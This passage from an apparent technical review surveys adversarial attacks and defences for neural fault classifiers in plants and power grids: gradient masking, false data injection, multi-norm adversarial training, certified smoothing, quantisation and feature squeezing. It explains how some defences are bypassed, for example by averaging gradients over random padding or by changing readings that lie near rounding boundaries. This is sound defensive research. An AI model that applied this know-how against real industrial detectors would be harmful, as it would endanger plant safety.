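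The signs can appear without any defence. On the undefended MLP, the transfer attack does more damage than PGD, possibly because this network also became so confident on many windows that its softmax saturated. The signs show that an attack is searching badly, and the cause can be the model, the defence or the attack's settings.

The adversarially trained TCN mostly passes, since PGD does slightly more damage than FGSM and noise does the least. But its accuracy barely falls as the attack budget grows, which resembles the third sign. A likely harmless explanation is that the model was trained on budgets across the whole range. Testing it with much larger budgets would help to check this, because accuracy must eventually collapse if the attack is working.

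Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not describe every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, say that it had become common to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into a network and concluded that the five signs miss some cases of masking.

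### Training against a single step

Adversarial training can also mask gradients if the training attack is too simple. A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust throughout the budget, or by learning to make the gradient at the original input point in the wrong direction, so that FGSM's single step lands somewhere harmless. Athalye and colleagues mention defences of this second kind. PGD can still find adversarial examples against them because it recomputes the gradient after each small step.

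The combined defence in the plant benchmark shows this pattern. It uses FGSM training at a budget of 0.1 and rounding. At an attack budget of 0.30, the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks is large on all three networks.

| Network | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| GRU | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| TCN | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Single-step training is a more likely cause of the gap than rounding, because rounding alone doesn't produce it. The quantised MLP and TCN score almost the same under FGSM and PGD, and the quantised GRU scores higher under PGD. However, the test of rounding alone used a coarser grid. Testing this defence only with the attack used in its training would have overstated its accuracy by 33 to 40 points.

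### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018 researchers knew that distillation had failed, and many tested new defences with iterative attacks. Athalye and colleagues re-examined the nine uncertified defences that claimed white-box robustness in papers accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of masking caused by the defence's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budget and attacker model set out in each original paper.

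The paper distinguishes three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, each with its own remedy for the attacker.

| Kind | What spoils the gradient | How the attacker recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding has no usable slope | Run the step as normal, but substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | Random changes make any single gradient misleading | Average the gradient over many random draws |
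| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of computations multiplies slopes until they are tiny or huge | Rewrite the search in other variables that avoid the chain |

The first remedy is simplest when the defence is a cleaning step g placed in front of a classifier f. A useful cleaning step returns something close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

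Each step of the attack is then slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The same reasoning applies to rounded sensor readings in a plant, because a rounded reading is close to the original.

Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy, one to 5% and one to 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%, but according to the paper the principle behind it has 0% accuracy and the ideal attack failed only because of imperfections in practice. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the original papers also proposed adding adversarial training. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The one from Mądry and colleagues kept 47%, and a variant tested at half the perturbation budget kept 15%.

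The failure of seven out of nine defences is strong evidence that designers' own tests are unreliable, because all nine papers had argued that their defence withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Such claims are fragile because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a designer has to show that no attack can succeed, so one successful attack is enough to refute the defence. The result is not a failure rate for defences in general, since the sample comes from one conference, covers only image classifiers, and leaves out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security.

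### False data in a power grid

Power-grid operators work out the state of their network from meter readings. A simplified model of the readings is z = Hx + e, where x is the state, H describes the network and e is measurement error. Software estimates the state and rejects the readings if they differ too much from those the estimate implies. An attacker who knows H and controls enough meters can add false data of the form Hc, which shifts the estimate by c. The implied readings also shift by Hc, so the difference stays the same and the check does not detect the false data. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to recognise false data by its statistical patterns.

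Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, attacked a neural network that detects false meter readings on a standard simulated grid with 118 nodes and 186 measurements. Their attack follows the gradient over many steps, keeps the false data in the form that passes the physical check, and has no limit on size. The detector normally caught 98.6% of the false readings, but the attack cut this to between 0.9% and 18.9%, depending on the number of compromised meters and the step size.

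With distillation, detection rates varied erratically between 1% and 58% across eight temperatures. (One entry reads 0.41%, almost certainly a typo for 41%.) The highest rate came at temperature 1, where the method does not inflate the scores, so the gains probably reflect differences between training runs. The attack also rescales each gradient to a fixed size, so only a gradient of exactly zero would stop it.

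Li and colleagues also argue against adversarial training, citing earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues in which it helped against single-step attacks but did poorly against iterative ones. Their own experiment doesn't fully test that claim, because it doesn't compare single-step with multi-step training. Adversarial training did raise detection, to between 5.9% and 69.3%, with the lowest rates at 75 compromised meters, the smallest number tested.

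With 90 compromised meters and the largest step size, detection rose from 5.9% to 69.3%, but the false data that still got through was about eight times larger. An operator would face fewer successful attacks, but each could distort the picture of the grid much more. Li and colleagues object mainly to the computing time, which rose from about 10 seconds to 650. Eleven minutes is not long for training a detector once, though computing time could become a serious problem on a much larger grid.

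Li and colleagues propose their own defence, which pads the 186 readings with zeros, placed at random before and after them, during both training and use. Nine extra zeros allow ten positions for the readings. If an attack designed for one position failed at all the others, the detector would catch it nine times out of ten. Accuracy on unattacked data stayed at about 96%. Under attack, detection rose sharply with the first one or two zeros and then levelled off instead of following the predicted curve. Li and colleagues attribute this to attacks that still work when the readings are in a different position, which the prediction assumes will not happen.

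Random padding is a stochastic defence in the sense of the 2018 re-evaluation, and the known way to attack such a defence is to average over the random draws. An attacker facing ten possible positions could average over all ten instead of sampling. The proposal was partly inspired by a randomised image defence by Xie and colleagues, one of the four that Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy.

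Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prepare false data for several paddings at once, but they expect this to take more effort and weaken the attack. They may be partly right, because the attacker has to finish within one sampling period, which is 2 to 4 seconds in a traditional control system, and can alter only the compromised meters. But ten times as many gradient calculations should still be manageable for a network this small. The published detection rates for padding therefore apply to an attacker who prepares for one padding and hopes it is the one used.

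## Training against one kind of change leaves others open

Adversarial training doesn't depend on hiding the gradient, which is why it survived the 2018 re-evaluation of conference defences better than most. Its weakness is that a network learns to withstand the changes that the training attack finds, and a real attacker can try others.

### The set that training searches

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause with changes from S, the set of allowed changes. Training alternates between the two halves of this min–max formula. For each small batch of examples, PGD or another attack searches S for the change that raises the loss most, while the network stays fixed. The training program then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked examples. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation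 Models*, justify this method with Danskin's theorem, which shows that the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the ordinary slope at the worst input. It is therefore enough to find that input and train on it. However, the theorem requires the exact worst input, and PGD finds only an approximation.

Changes outside S never enter the formula, so nothing pushes the network to handle them well. Suppose S allows each of the 1,664 readings in the plant window (52 sensors over 32 time steps) to move by up to 0.1 standard deviations. If they all move by the full amount, the change has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √1,664, or 4.08. An attacker with an L2 budget of 4.08 can make that change, but can also concentrate the same length on far fewer readings, moving some of them further than S allows.

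| Change | Largest single change | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,664 readings move by 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.08 | 166 |
| One sensor's 32 readings move by 0.72 | 0.72 | 4.08 | 23 |
| One reading moves by 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |

Only the first of these changes lies inside S. The last moves a reading 41 times as far as any change in the training data for an L-infinity defence. That ratio is the square root of the number of readings, so it grows with longer windows and more sensors.

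A defender could instead train on every change with an L2 length of up to 4.08, which covers all of S and the other two rows. But that set is vastly larger, and some changes in it could make the readings of one fault identical to those of another, in which case no network could classify both correctly.

### Training at a single budget

A defence can also fail within its own norm if the training budget never varies. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained the plant's TCN on FGSM examples with a fixed budget of 0.1. The network kept its clean accuracy of 0.90 but gained no protection against attacks with budgets of 0.05 or 0.2.

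The failure at 0.2 is expected because those changes lie outside S, but changes of 0.05 lie inside it, so the failure there needs another explanation. FGSM moves every reading by the full budget, so all its training examples lie at the corners of the allowed box. A network can do well on these examples by recognising the pattern that FGSM leaves at that one size, without becoming more robust in general. The unchanged clean accuracy is consistent with this explanation, since the three broader or stronger versions of the training all reduced it to 0.77 or 0.78.

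Pozdnyakov and colleagues conclude that training at a specific budget need not reduce clean accuracy. Their table supports this only for FGSM training, which searches S least thoroughly. PGD training at the same single budget of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy to 0.78, almost as much as PGD training over the whole range did.

### A proof that some protections exclude each other

Including every likely change in S, the set of changes a model is trained against, does not always protect the model from all of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that this cannot work in at least one simple setting, however large the network or long the training.

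In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong reading, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d readings are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean y × η and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak reading gives almost no information about the label, but many together can be very informative.

With 1,664 weak readings and α = 2, for example, η is 0.049. A model that adds up the weak readings and takes the sign of the total is right 97.7% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.098, can shift every weak reading so that together they look exactly like readings from the opposite label, but can only move the strong reading from 1 to about 0.9.

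By contrast, an L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can change the strong reading from 1 to −1 by using the whole budget on it. Spreading the budget over the weak readings would move each by only about 0.001, which has almost no effect. So the strong reading is reliable against the L-infinity attacker, and the weak ones are reliable against the L1 attacker.

A model cannot use both kinds of evidence to work out which has been altered. The proof shows this by comparing what the model receives in each case.

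| True label | Attack | Strong reading looks like | Weak readings look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | L-infinity | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | L1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | L-infinity | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | L1 | −1 | +1 |

The first two rows produce statistically identical inputs with opposite correct answers, and so do the last two. Let p be the probability that the model answers +1 when the strong reading looks like +1 and the weak ones like −1, and q the probability that it answers +1 in the opposite case. Its accuracies are then:

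Under the L-infinity attack: ½(1 + p − q)

Under the L1 attack: ½(1 + q − p)

A model's accuracies against the two attacks always add up to 100%, so their average is 50%, which a model could achieve by ignoring the readings and always answering +1. Other attacks within the budgets could lower accuracy further, so the worst-case average is at most 50%.

The theorem depends on budgets just large enough to completely reverse each kind of evidence. With smaller budgets the conflict can disappear, and the paper describes settings in which a non-linear model withstands both attacks. The proof extends to other pairs of "dual" norms, whose orders satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, and a similar proof covers L-infinity changes paired with small rotations and shifts of an image. Neither proof covers L-infinity paired with L2, for which Tramèr and Boneh cite a separate result about data lying on two concentric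 spheres. They also caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable.

The theorem might also not apply to plants that duplicate important instruments, as many do, because it assumes there is only one strong reading. If three sensors all report x₀ and the model adds their readings, the total is 3. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can lower that total only to 1, and the L-infinity attacker can lower it only to about 2.7. The model withstands both attacks if the three sensors agree when nobody is tampering with them and the attacker's budget doesn't grow with the number of sensors.

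### What the conflict costs on images

Tramèr and Boneh also measured the trade-off on real data by training networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the budgets were 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
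| L-infinity only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, average loss | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, worst loss | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The L-infinity network resists L-infinity attacks very well but has almost no defence against L1 and L2 attacks. Training on all three raises union accuracy to about 50%, but a single network that matched the best specialist in every column could reach 71.8%. Part of this gap comes from gradient masking rather than the kind of conflict the theorem describes, because the L1 and L2 attacks used in training missed harmful changes that gradient-free attacks found.

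The trade-off was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training on the worse of the L1 and L-infinity attacks gave a union accuracy of 61.1%, compared with a possible 66.2%. The MNIST result is therefore a poor guide to the size of the trade-off in general.

Even union accuracy can overstate robustness if the attacker can blend two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by giving the attacker a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Blending L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Blending L-infinity with L1 changes had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

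The small effect in the second case agrees with the theory. In a linear model, an attack with half its budget does half the damage, so a blend of two attacks can never do more damage than the stronger one alone. This argument doesn't apply to rotations and shifts, which move information to different inputs instead of adding to their values. The closest equivalent in a plant is probably a delayed signal that also carries small changes, which the plant benchmark doesn't test.

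### Protection that transfers, and protection that harms

These experiments use one budget for each norm, and the choice of budget can affect which attack looks stronger. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, avoided this problem by testing a range of budgets for each type of change. They used images from 100 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and five types of change: L-infinity, L2, L1, changes to the values used in JPEG compression, and elastic distortions that shift pixels along a smooth pattern. They trained a separate network for each type and size of change, then tested every network against 32 attacks.

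Training against strong elastic distortions raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all the other attacks. This is worse than a lack of transfer, because an assessor who tested only the elastic attack would record an improvement in a network that had become more vulnerable to the other attacks. Kang and colleagues stress that a test at a single size could not have revealed the effect. They also show that deliberately lopsided budgets make the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they do in the full results.

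Training against L2 changes transferred better than training against L-infinity changes. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all the others. This may be because an L2 set around the plant window includes both small changes to many inputs and larger changes to a few, while an L-infinity set excludes the larger changes. L2 training might therefore be a better starting point for a fault classifier, but the evidence comes from photographs and from attacks that aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

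### Large changes to a few readings

Sparse attacks, which change only a few inputs, are the most plausible way around an L-infinity defence in a plant, because an intruder who controls one instrument has no reason to keep the change small. The study of one-variable attacks mentioned earlier found fault classifiers vulnerable to such attacks.

The power-grid attack by Li and colleagues is less sparse, since even its smallest version controls 75 of 186 meters. But it doesn't limit the size of each change, so an L-infinity budget describes it poorly too.

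Some image results suggest that training on L1 changes helps against L0 attacks. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tested several CIFAR-10 networks against an L0 attack that none of them had trained on. The network trained on L1 changes classified 79.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 67.5% for the L2 network and 55.5% for the L-infinity network. The paper's own method trains on both L1 and L-infinity changes and also scored 55.5%, so including L1 changes in the training didn't preserve the benefit.

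Even the benefit of pure L1 training may not carry over to sensors. An image pixel lies between 0 and 1, so changing ten pixels produces an L1 change of at most 10. As Maini and colleagues point out, an L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can therefore make any change that an L0 attacker limited to ten pixels can make. A standardised sensor reading is bounded only by the limits of the instrument or a plausibility check. Ten readings could each move by five standard deviations, which would be an L1 change of 50.

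### Training on several norms at once

There are three simple ways to put several norms into one training run. The "max" method runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on whichever example has the highest loss:

min over θ of the average of [max over p of max over δ in S_p of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here S_p is the set of changes allowed under norm p. The "average" method replaces the first max inside the brackets with a mean over the norms, so good results under some norms can offset a bad result under another. With three norms, both methods take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Random sampling attacks each example or batch under just one norm, picked at random, which keeps training time close to that for a single norm.

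Maini and colleagues proposed a fourth method, multi steepest descent, because the separate attacks in the max method each ignore the room that the other norms allow. Their attack is a version of PGD that chooses between norms at every step:

1. From the current change δ, it computes one candidate step for each norm. The L-infinity step moves every input by the same amount, the L2 step moves inputs in proportion to their slopes, and the L1 step moves only those with the largest slopes.
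2. It projects each candidate back into the set allowed under its own norm.
3. It keeps the candidate with the highest loss and continues from there.

They tested on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. On MNIST, they reported union accuracy of 58.4% for their method, 42.1% for the max method and 34.9% for the average method. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 47.0% for their method, 34.9% for the max method and 40.6% for the average method. The max method was also hard to tune on MNIST, where only 10% of the settings they tried gave more than 40%.

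RAMP builds on the max method. It picks the two norms whose allowed sets have the largest volumes, normally L1 and L-infinity on CIFAR-10, and trains on the worse of those two attacks. It then adds a penalty when the network's output probabilities differ between the two attacked versions of an image, but only for images the network still classifies correctly under the first attack. The penalty is meant to keep the network from losing protection against one norm as it learns to resist the other. RAMP also mixes in some ordinary training on clean images, layer by layer, wherever clean and adversarial training push the parameters in broadly the same direction.

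Jiang and Singh compare these methods on the same ResNet-18 network, with CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They use AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that needs no manual tuning. The results for the older methods come from earlier work by Croce and Hein.

| Training method | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
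| Random choice of L1 or L-infinity | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

Multi steepest descent no longer has its 12-point lead over the max method on CIFAR-10. Its score fell from 47.0% to 43.9%, which stronger attacks can explain, while the max method's score rose from 34.9% to 44.0%. Stronger attacks can't explain that rise, so the max method must have been trained better the second time. The original comparison therefore mostly measured how hard the max method was to tune.

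RAMP's lead is too small to mean much. Its union accuracy varied by 0.6 points over five training runs, and the max method's varied by 0.7. The 44.6% also comes from a heavier penalty than the one Jiang and Singh choose for their main experiments. With that lighter penalty, RAMP scores 44.0%, the same as the max method. RAMP does take less computing time.

Every union accuracy in the table is within two points of the lowest score in its row, so the attacks mostly break the same images, as Tramèr and Boneh found in their networks. If fault classifiers behave the same way, the union accuracy of the adversarially trained TCN is probably in the upper half of its possible range, 0.57 to 0.72, though this is only a guess.

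### Guarantees in one norm

The proofs behind certified methods also hold only for a particular set of changes. Randomised smoothing, one of the most widely used, adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and reports the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the most common answer appears with probability p, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the reported answer:

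R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula comes from the worst case for the defender, a flat decision boundary, where p determines the exact distance to the boundary.

With noise of 0.5 and a top probability of 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. On the plant window, this guarantees that the answer won't change if any single reading moves by up to 1.16 standard deviations. If one sensor is off by a constant amount throughout the window, the guarantee holds up to 0.21. If all 1,664 readings can move, it covers only 1.16/√1,664, or about 0.03 each. At that size, the benchmark's attacks had already done most of their damage to the unprotected TCN.

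A top probability of 0.99 is also optimistic. Random noise of 0.3 reduced the unprotected TCN's accuracy to 0.42, so the classifier would need retraining on noisy data. Even then, it might never reach 0.99 on most windows with noise of 0.5. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes a high p harder to achieve.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) rejects smoothing because it requires too much computation for practical use. That objection is weaker for a plant that produces a reading every three minutes, because a small network could process thousands of noisy copies of each reading before the next one arrives.

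Their alternative, CURE, calculates guarantees without random sampling. It builds on interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and checks whether the correct class is still guaranteed to score highest. CURE trains the network on such ranges for both L-infinity and L2 changes and encourages the safety margins under the two norms to match. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images proven to be classified correctly under changes of up to 8/255 (L-infinity), 0.5 (L2) and 1 (L1).

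| Certified training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE, trained from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE, fine-tuned from the L-infinity network | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

A zero here means that the proof failed for every image, which is weaker than showing that an attack succeeds on every image. Even so, a certificate in one norm clearly says little about another. CURE raises the proven union accuracy from 3.5% to 29.3%, a gain of 25.8 points. (The paper's abstract says that CURE improves union robustness "to" 25.8% on CIFAR-10, but that figure is the gain.)

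The network with the best union result classifies only 40.2% of unattacked images correctly, and its L1 budget is a twelfth of the one in the RAMP comparison. However good its certificate, a fault classifier that misclassified most ordinary data would be hard for a plant operator to justify.

### How far the gap has closed by 2026

For the three standard norms on CIFAR-10, the trade-off has become fairly small. Jiang and Singh's ResNet-18 trained only against L-infinity attacks scores 84.2% without an attack and 47.4% under L-infinity attacks. The RAMP version scores 81.2% and 46.0%, with a union accuracy of 44.6%. Covering two more norms therefore lowers clean accuracy by about three points and L-infinity robustness by one or two. Most of this progress came from researchers learning to train the 2019 max method properly.

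Larger networks and more data have since helped more than new training methods. Jiang and Singh's best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 53.3%, from a much larger network whose initial training used extra data. Random sampling between L1 and L-infinity reaches 51.6% on the same network, less than two points lower, but only 42.4% on the ResNet-18. On ImageNet, the best union accuracy in the paper is 29.1%.

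*Generalist++* (2025) reports "union" scores of 55.67% on a ResNet-18 and 60.68% on a larger network, covering only L-infinity and L2 attacks. Each is exactly the average of the two AutoAttack scores reported beside it. True union accuracy cannot exceed the lower of those two scores, which is 46.24% for the ResNet-18 and 53.29% for the larger network.

*S2O* (2026) uses the standard definition. It adds a different form of regularisation to RAMP and claims the best union accuracy so far at two other sets of budgets. RAMP alone had reached about 60% with the L-infinity budget cut to 2/255, and about 37% with the L2 budget tripled. The choice of budgets therefore changes union accuracy far more than any of the training methods does.

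Two other papers include multi-norm training as one of several settings. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) picks one norm for each batch, the low-compute approach used by earlier random-sampling methods. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trains a newer type of image network on L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together and finds that its accuracy under attack still falls in this setting.

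Attacks that a network has not trained on remain a much larger problem. Jiang and Singh tested a RAMP network against six such attacks, including the L0 attack, elastic distortions, and artificial fog and snow. It classified 26.1% of images correctly under all six, compared with 19.1% for a network trained only on L-infinity changes. Training on more norms helped a little, but an attacker who could choose among the six would still defeat the RAMP network on about three images in four.

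## Cleaning inputs and flagging attacks

Some defences work on the sensor readings instead of training the network on attacks. Quantisation and autoencoders are meant to remove attacks from every input, while feature squeezing is meant to detect an attacked input and raise an alarm. None of the three has to be trained on known attacks, which is an advantage because adversarial training protects poorly against attacks that were not in the training data.

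### Rounding readings to a grid

Suppose quantisation rounds each reading to the nearest multiple of 0.25 standard deviations, so the rounding boundaries lie at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and so on. Rounding can then erase a small change that stays between two boundaries and enlarge one that crosses a boundary.

| Original reading | Attacked reading | Change | After rounding | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
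| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.25 |

Rounding removes the change from some readings and enlarges it in others, and over many readings these effects cancel out. If readings fall evenly within cells 0.25 wide, a change of 0.1 pushes 40% of them over a boundary. Each of those moves by 0.25, so the average change is still 0.1. In the linear example, the attacked fault score therefore stays at about −6 after rounding.

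Rounding adds a small random error to each reading, and over 100 readings these errors typically shift the score by about 0.7. That is too little to undo an attack that ends at −6. But DeepFool, with its usual 2% overshoot, stops at −0.08, so a random shift of this size sends the score back above zero almost half the time. Carlini–Wagner also stops close to the boundary unless the attacker asks for a more confident wrong answer. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, give the same explanation for images, saying that these attacks are impressive because they change as little as possible, which also makes them easy to remove.

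This fits the plant benchmark, where the quantised TCN scored 0.81 under DeepFool and 0.29 under FGSM, which always uses its full perturbation budget. The real network recovered far more than half of the DeepFool windows, probably because the region of wrong answers near an ordinary window is narrow and most random shifts lead out of it. The high scores therefore reflect where these attacks stop more than how robust the network is.

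Quantisation helps more at small budgets than the linear example suggests. At a budget of 0.03, the quantised TCN scored 0.77 under FGSM, compared with 0.49 for the unprotected one. Retraining on rounded data may explain this, since the network has to learn to tolerate rounding errors. Most of the advantage had gone by a budget of 0.09, where the scores were 0.49 and 0.41.

A coarser grid erases larger changes but also erases information about the faults. Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured the TCN's clean accuracy with seven grids. The spacing in this table assumes each grid covers eight standard deviations.

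| Levels | Spacing | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 0.063 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.90 |

With 256 levels the classifier loses no accuracy, but rounding barely changes the data, so the defence is weaker. The researchers chose 32 levels as a compromise. If the levels were about 0.25 apart, their largest attack budget of 0.3 could push every reading over at least one boundary.

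An attacker who knows the rounding grid can do even better by changing only the readings close to a boundary. In the linear example, changes totalling about 0.4 across 17 such readings are enough to hide the fault, compared with a total of 4 without rounding. Rounding can therefore reduce the L1 norm of the change an attack needs, though none of the six attacks in the benchmark used this method.

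### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder compresses the window into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the window from that list. During training, the engineer adds noise to clean windows and penalises the difference between the rebuilt window and the clean one:

L = ‖AE(x + noise) − x‖₁

The short list of numbers cannot hold every detail, so the autoencoder learns to keep common patterns, such as sensors that rise and fall together, and to drop the rest. The defence relies on the attack being in the part that is dropped.

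Compressing inputs with an autoencoder also removes some of the evidence about faults. Putting the benchmark's simple autoencoder in front of the TCN lowered the TCN's accuracy on clean data from 0.90 to 0.75. Retraining the TCN on reconstructed windows raised this only to 0.77, so most of the loss seems to come from the compression itself. Pozdnyakov and colleagues think better autoencoders could do much more, but say researchers need to study how vulnerable the autoencoders themselves are.

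A related experiment on images gives some reason for doubt. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defence based on principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The defence compresses each handwritten digit to a limited number of these components, converts it back into an image and passes it to a convolutional network. With at least 25 components, the network was 99% accurate but no harder to attack than an unprotected one, because attackers can make changes that survive the compression.

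Another version of the defence passed the compressed digit directly to a simpler network. Keeping 25 components instead of all 784 nearly tripled the change an attacker needed. But this network was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, so comparing it only with its uncompressed version would have been misleading.

### Comparing two answers

Feature squeezing uses a simplified copy of the input to look for attacks:

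1. The classifier processes the original input and reports a probability for each class.
2. A "squeezer" simplifies the input, for instance by rounding it or smoothing out differences between neighbouring values.
3. The classifier processes the simplified input.
4. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The score is:

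score = ‖g(x) − g(squeeze(x))‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of class probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked window a 0.9 probability of being normal and 0.1 of being a fault, but gives the rounded version of that window 0.2 and 0.8. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. An ordinary window whose probabilities move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.93 and 0.07 after rounding scores only 0.04.

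Xu and colleagues tested this on Carlini–Wagner attacks, using a squeezer that replaces each pixel with the median of a two-by-two block. They chose the threshold that gave the highest overall detection accuracy on half of the images, then measured the results on the other half.

| Images | Threshold | Attacks flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.11 | 99.3% | 1.7% |
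| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.74 | 95.3% | 20.3% |

They attribute the high rate of false alarms on photographs to the classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of unattacked images and gave unstable answers on many of them. That would be a problem in a plant, because a fault classifier is likely to be least stable while the process is moving between states, which is also when operators most need reliable information.

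The original *Feature Squeezing* paper combines several squeezers and tests them against eleven attacks. It reports detecting 98% of attacks on digits and 85% on two sets of photographs, with false alarms on about 5% of ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concludes that different types of attack require different squeezers.

None of these attacks took the detector into account. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger versions of existing attacks could get past the combined detector with little visible distortion. This is consistent with what the rounding example would predict, since the model gives the same wrong answer before and after squeezing if an attack pushes the input well past the decision boundary.

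*Feature Squeezing* makes a good argument that even imperfect detection is useful because it can reveal failed attempts while an attacker is still searching for one that works. This helps less against transfer attacks, where the attacker can do most of the searching on a substitute model.

### False alarms in a control room

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. A classifier that processes one window a minute processes 1,440 a day, so even a low rate of one false alarm per 1,000 windows would give operators about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 526 a year, from a single classifier. The rates in the image studies would produce many more.

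| Ordinary windows flagged | False alarms a day |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 1.7% (digits) | 25 |
| 5% (several squeezers) | 72 |
| 20.3% (photographs) | 292 |

Attacks are also rare. If one window in 100,000 is under attack, the detector will process one attacked window about every 69 days. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will raise about 100 false alarms in that time, so about 99% of its alarms will be false even if it never misses an attack. Operators might reasonably start to ignore it.

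Waiting for several alarms in a row would help rule out false alarms, because a real attack would probably last for more than one window. The benefit would be limited, though, because consecutive windows in the plant benchmark can share 31 of their 32 time steps, and whatever causes one false alarm is likely to cause several. An engineer would have to measure the false-alarm rate on long recordings of the plant, including start-ups, shutdowns and maintenance.

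A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Carlini and Wagner, after studying detectors, recommended reporting both.

### Detectors against an attacker who knows about them

In that study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew how it worked but not its parameters. Six of the ten were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them.

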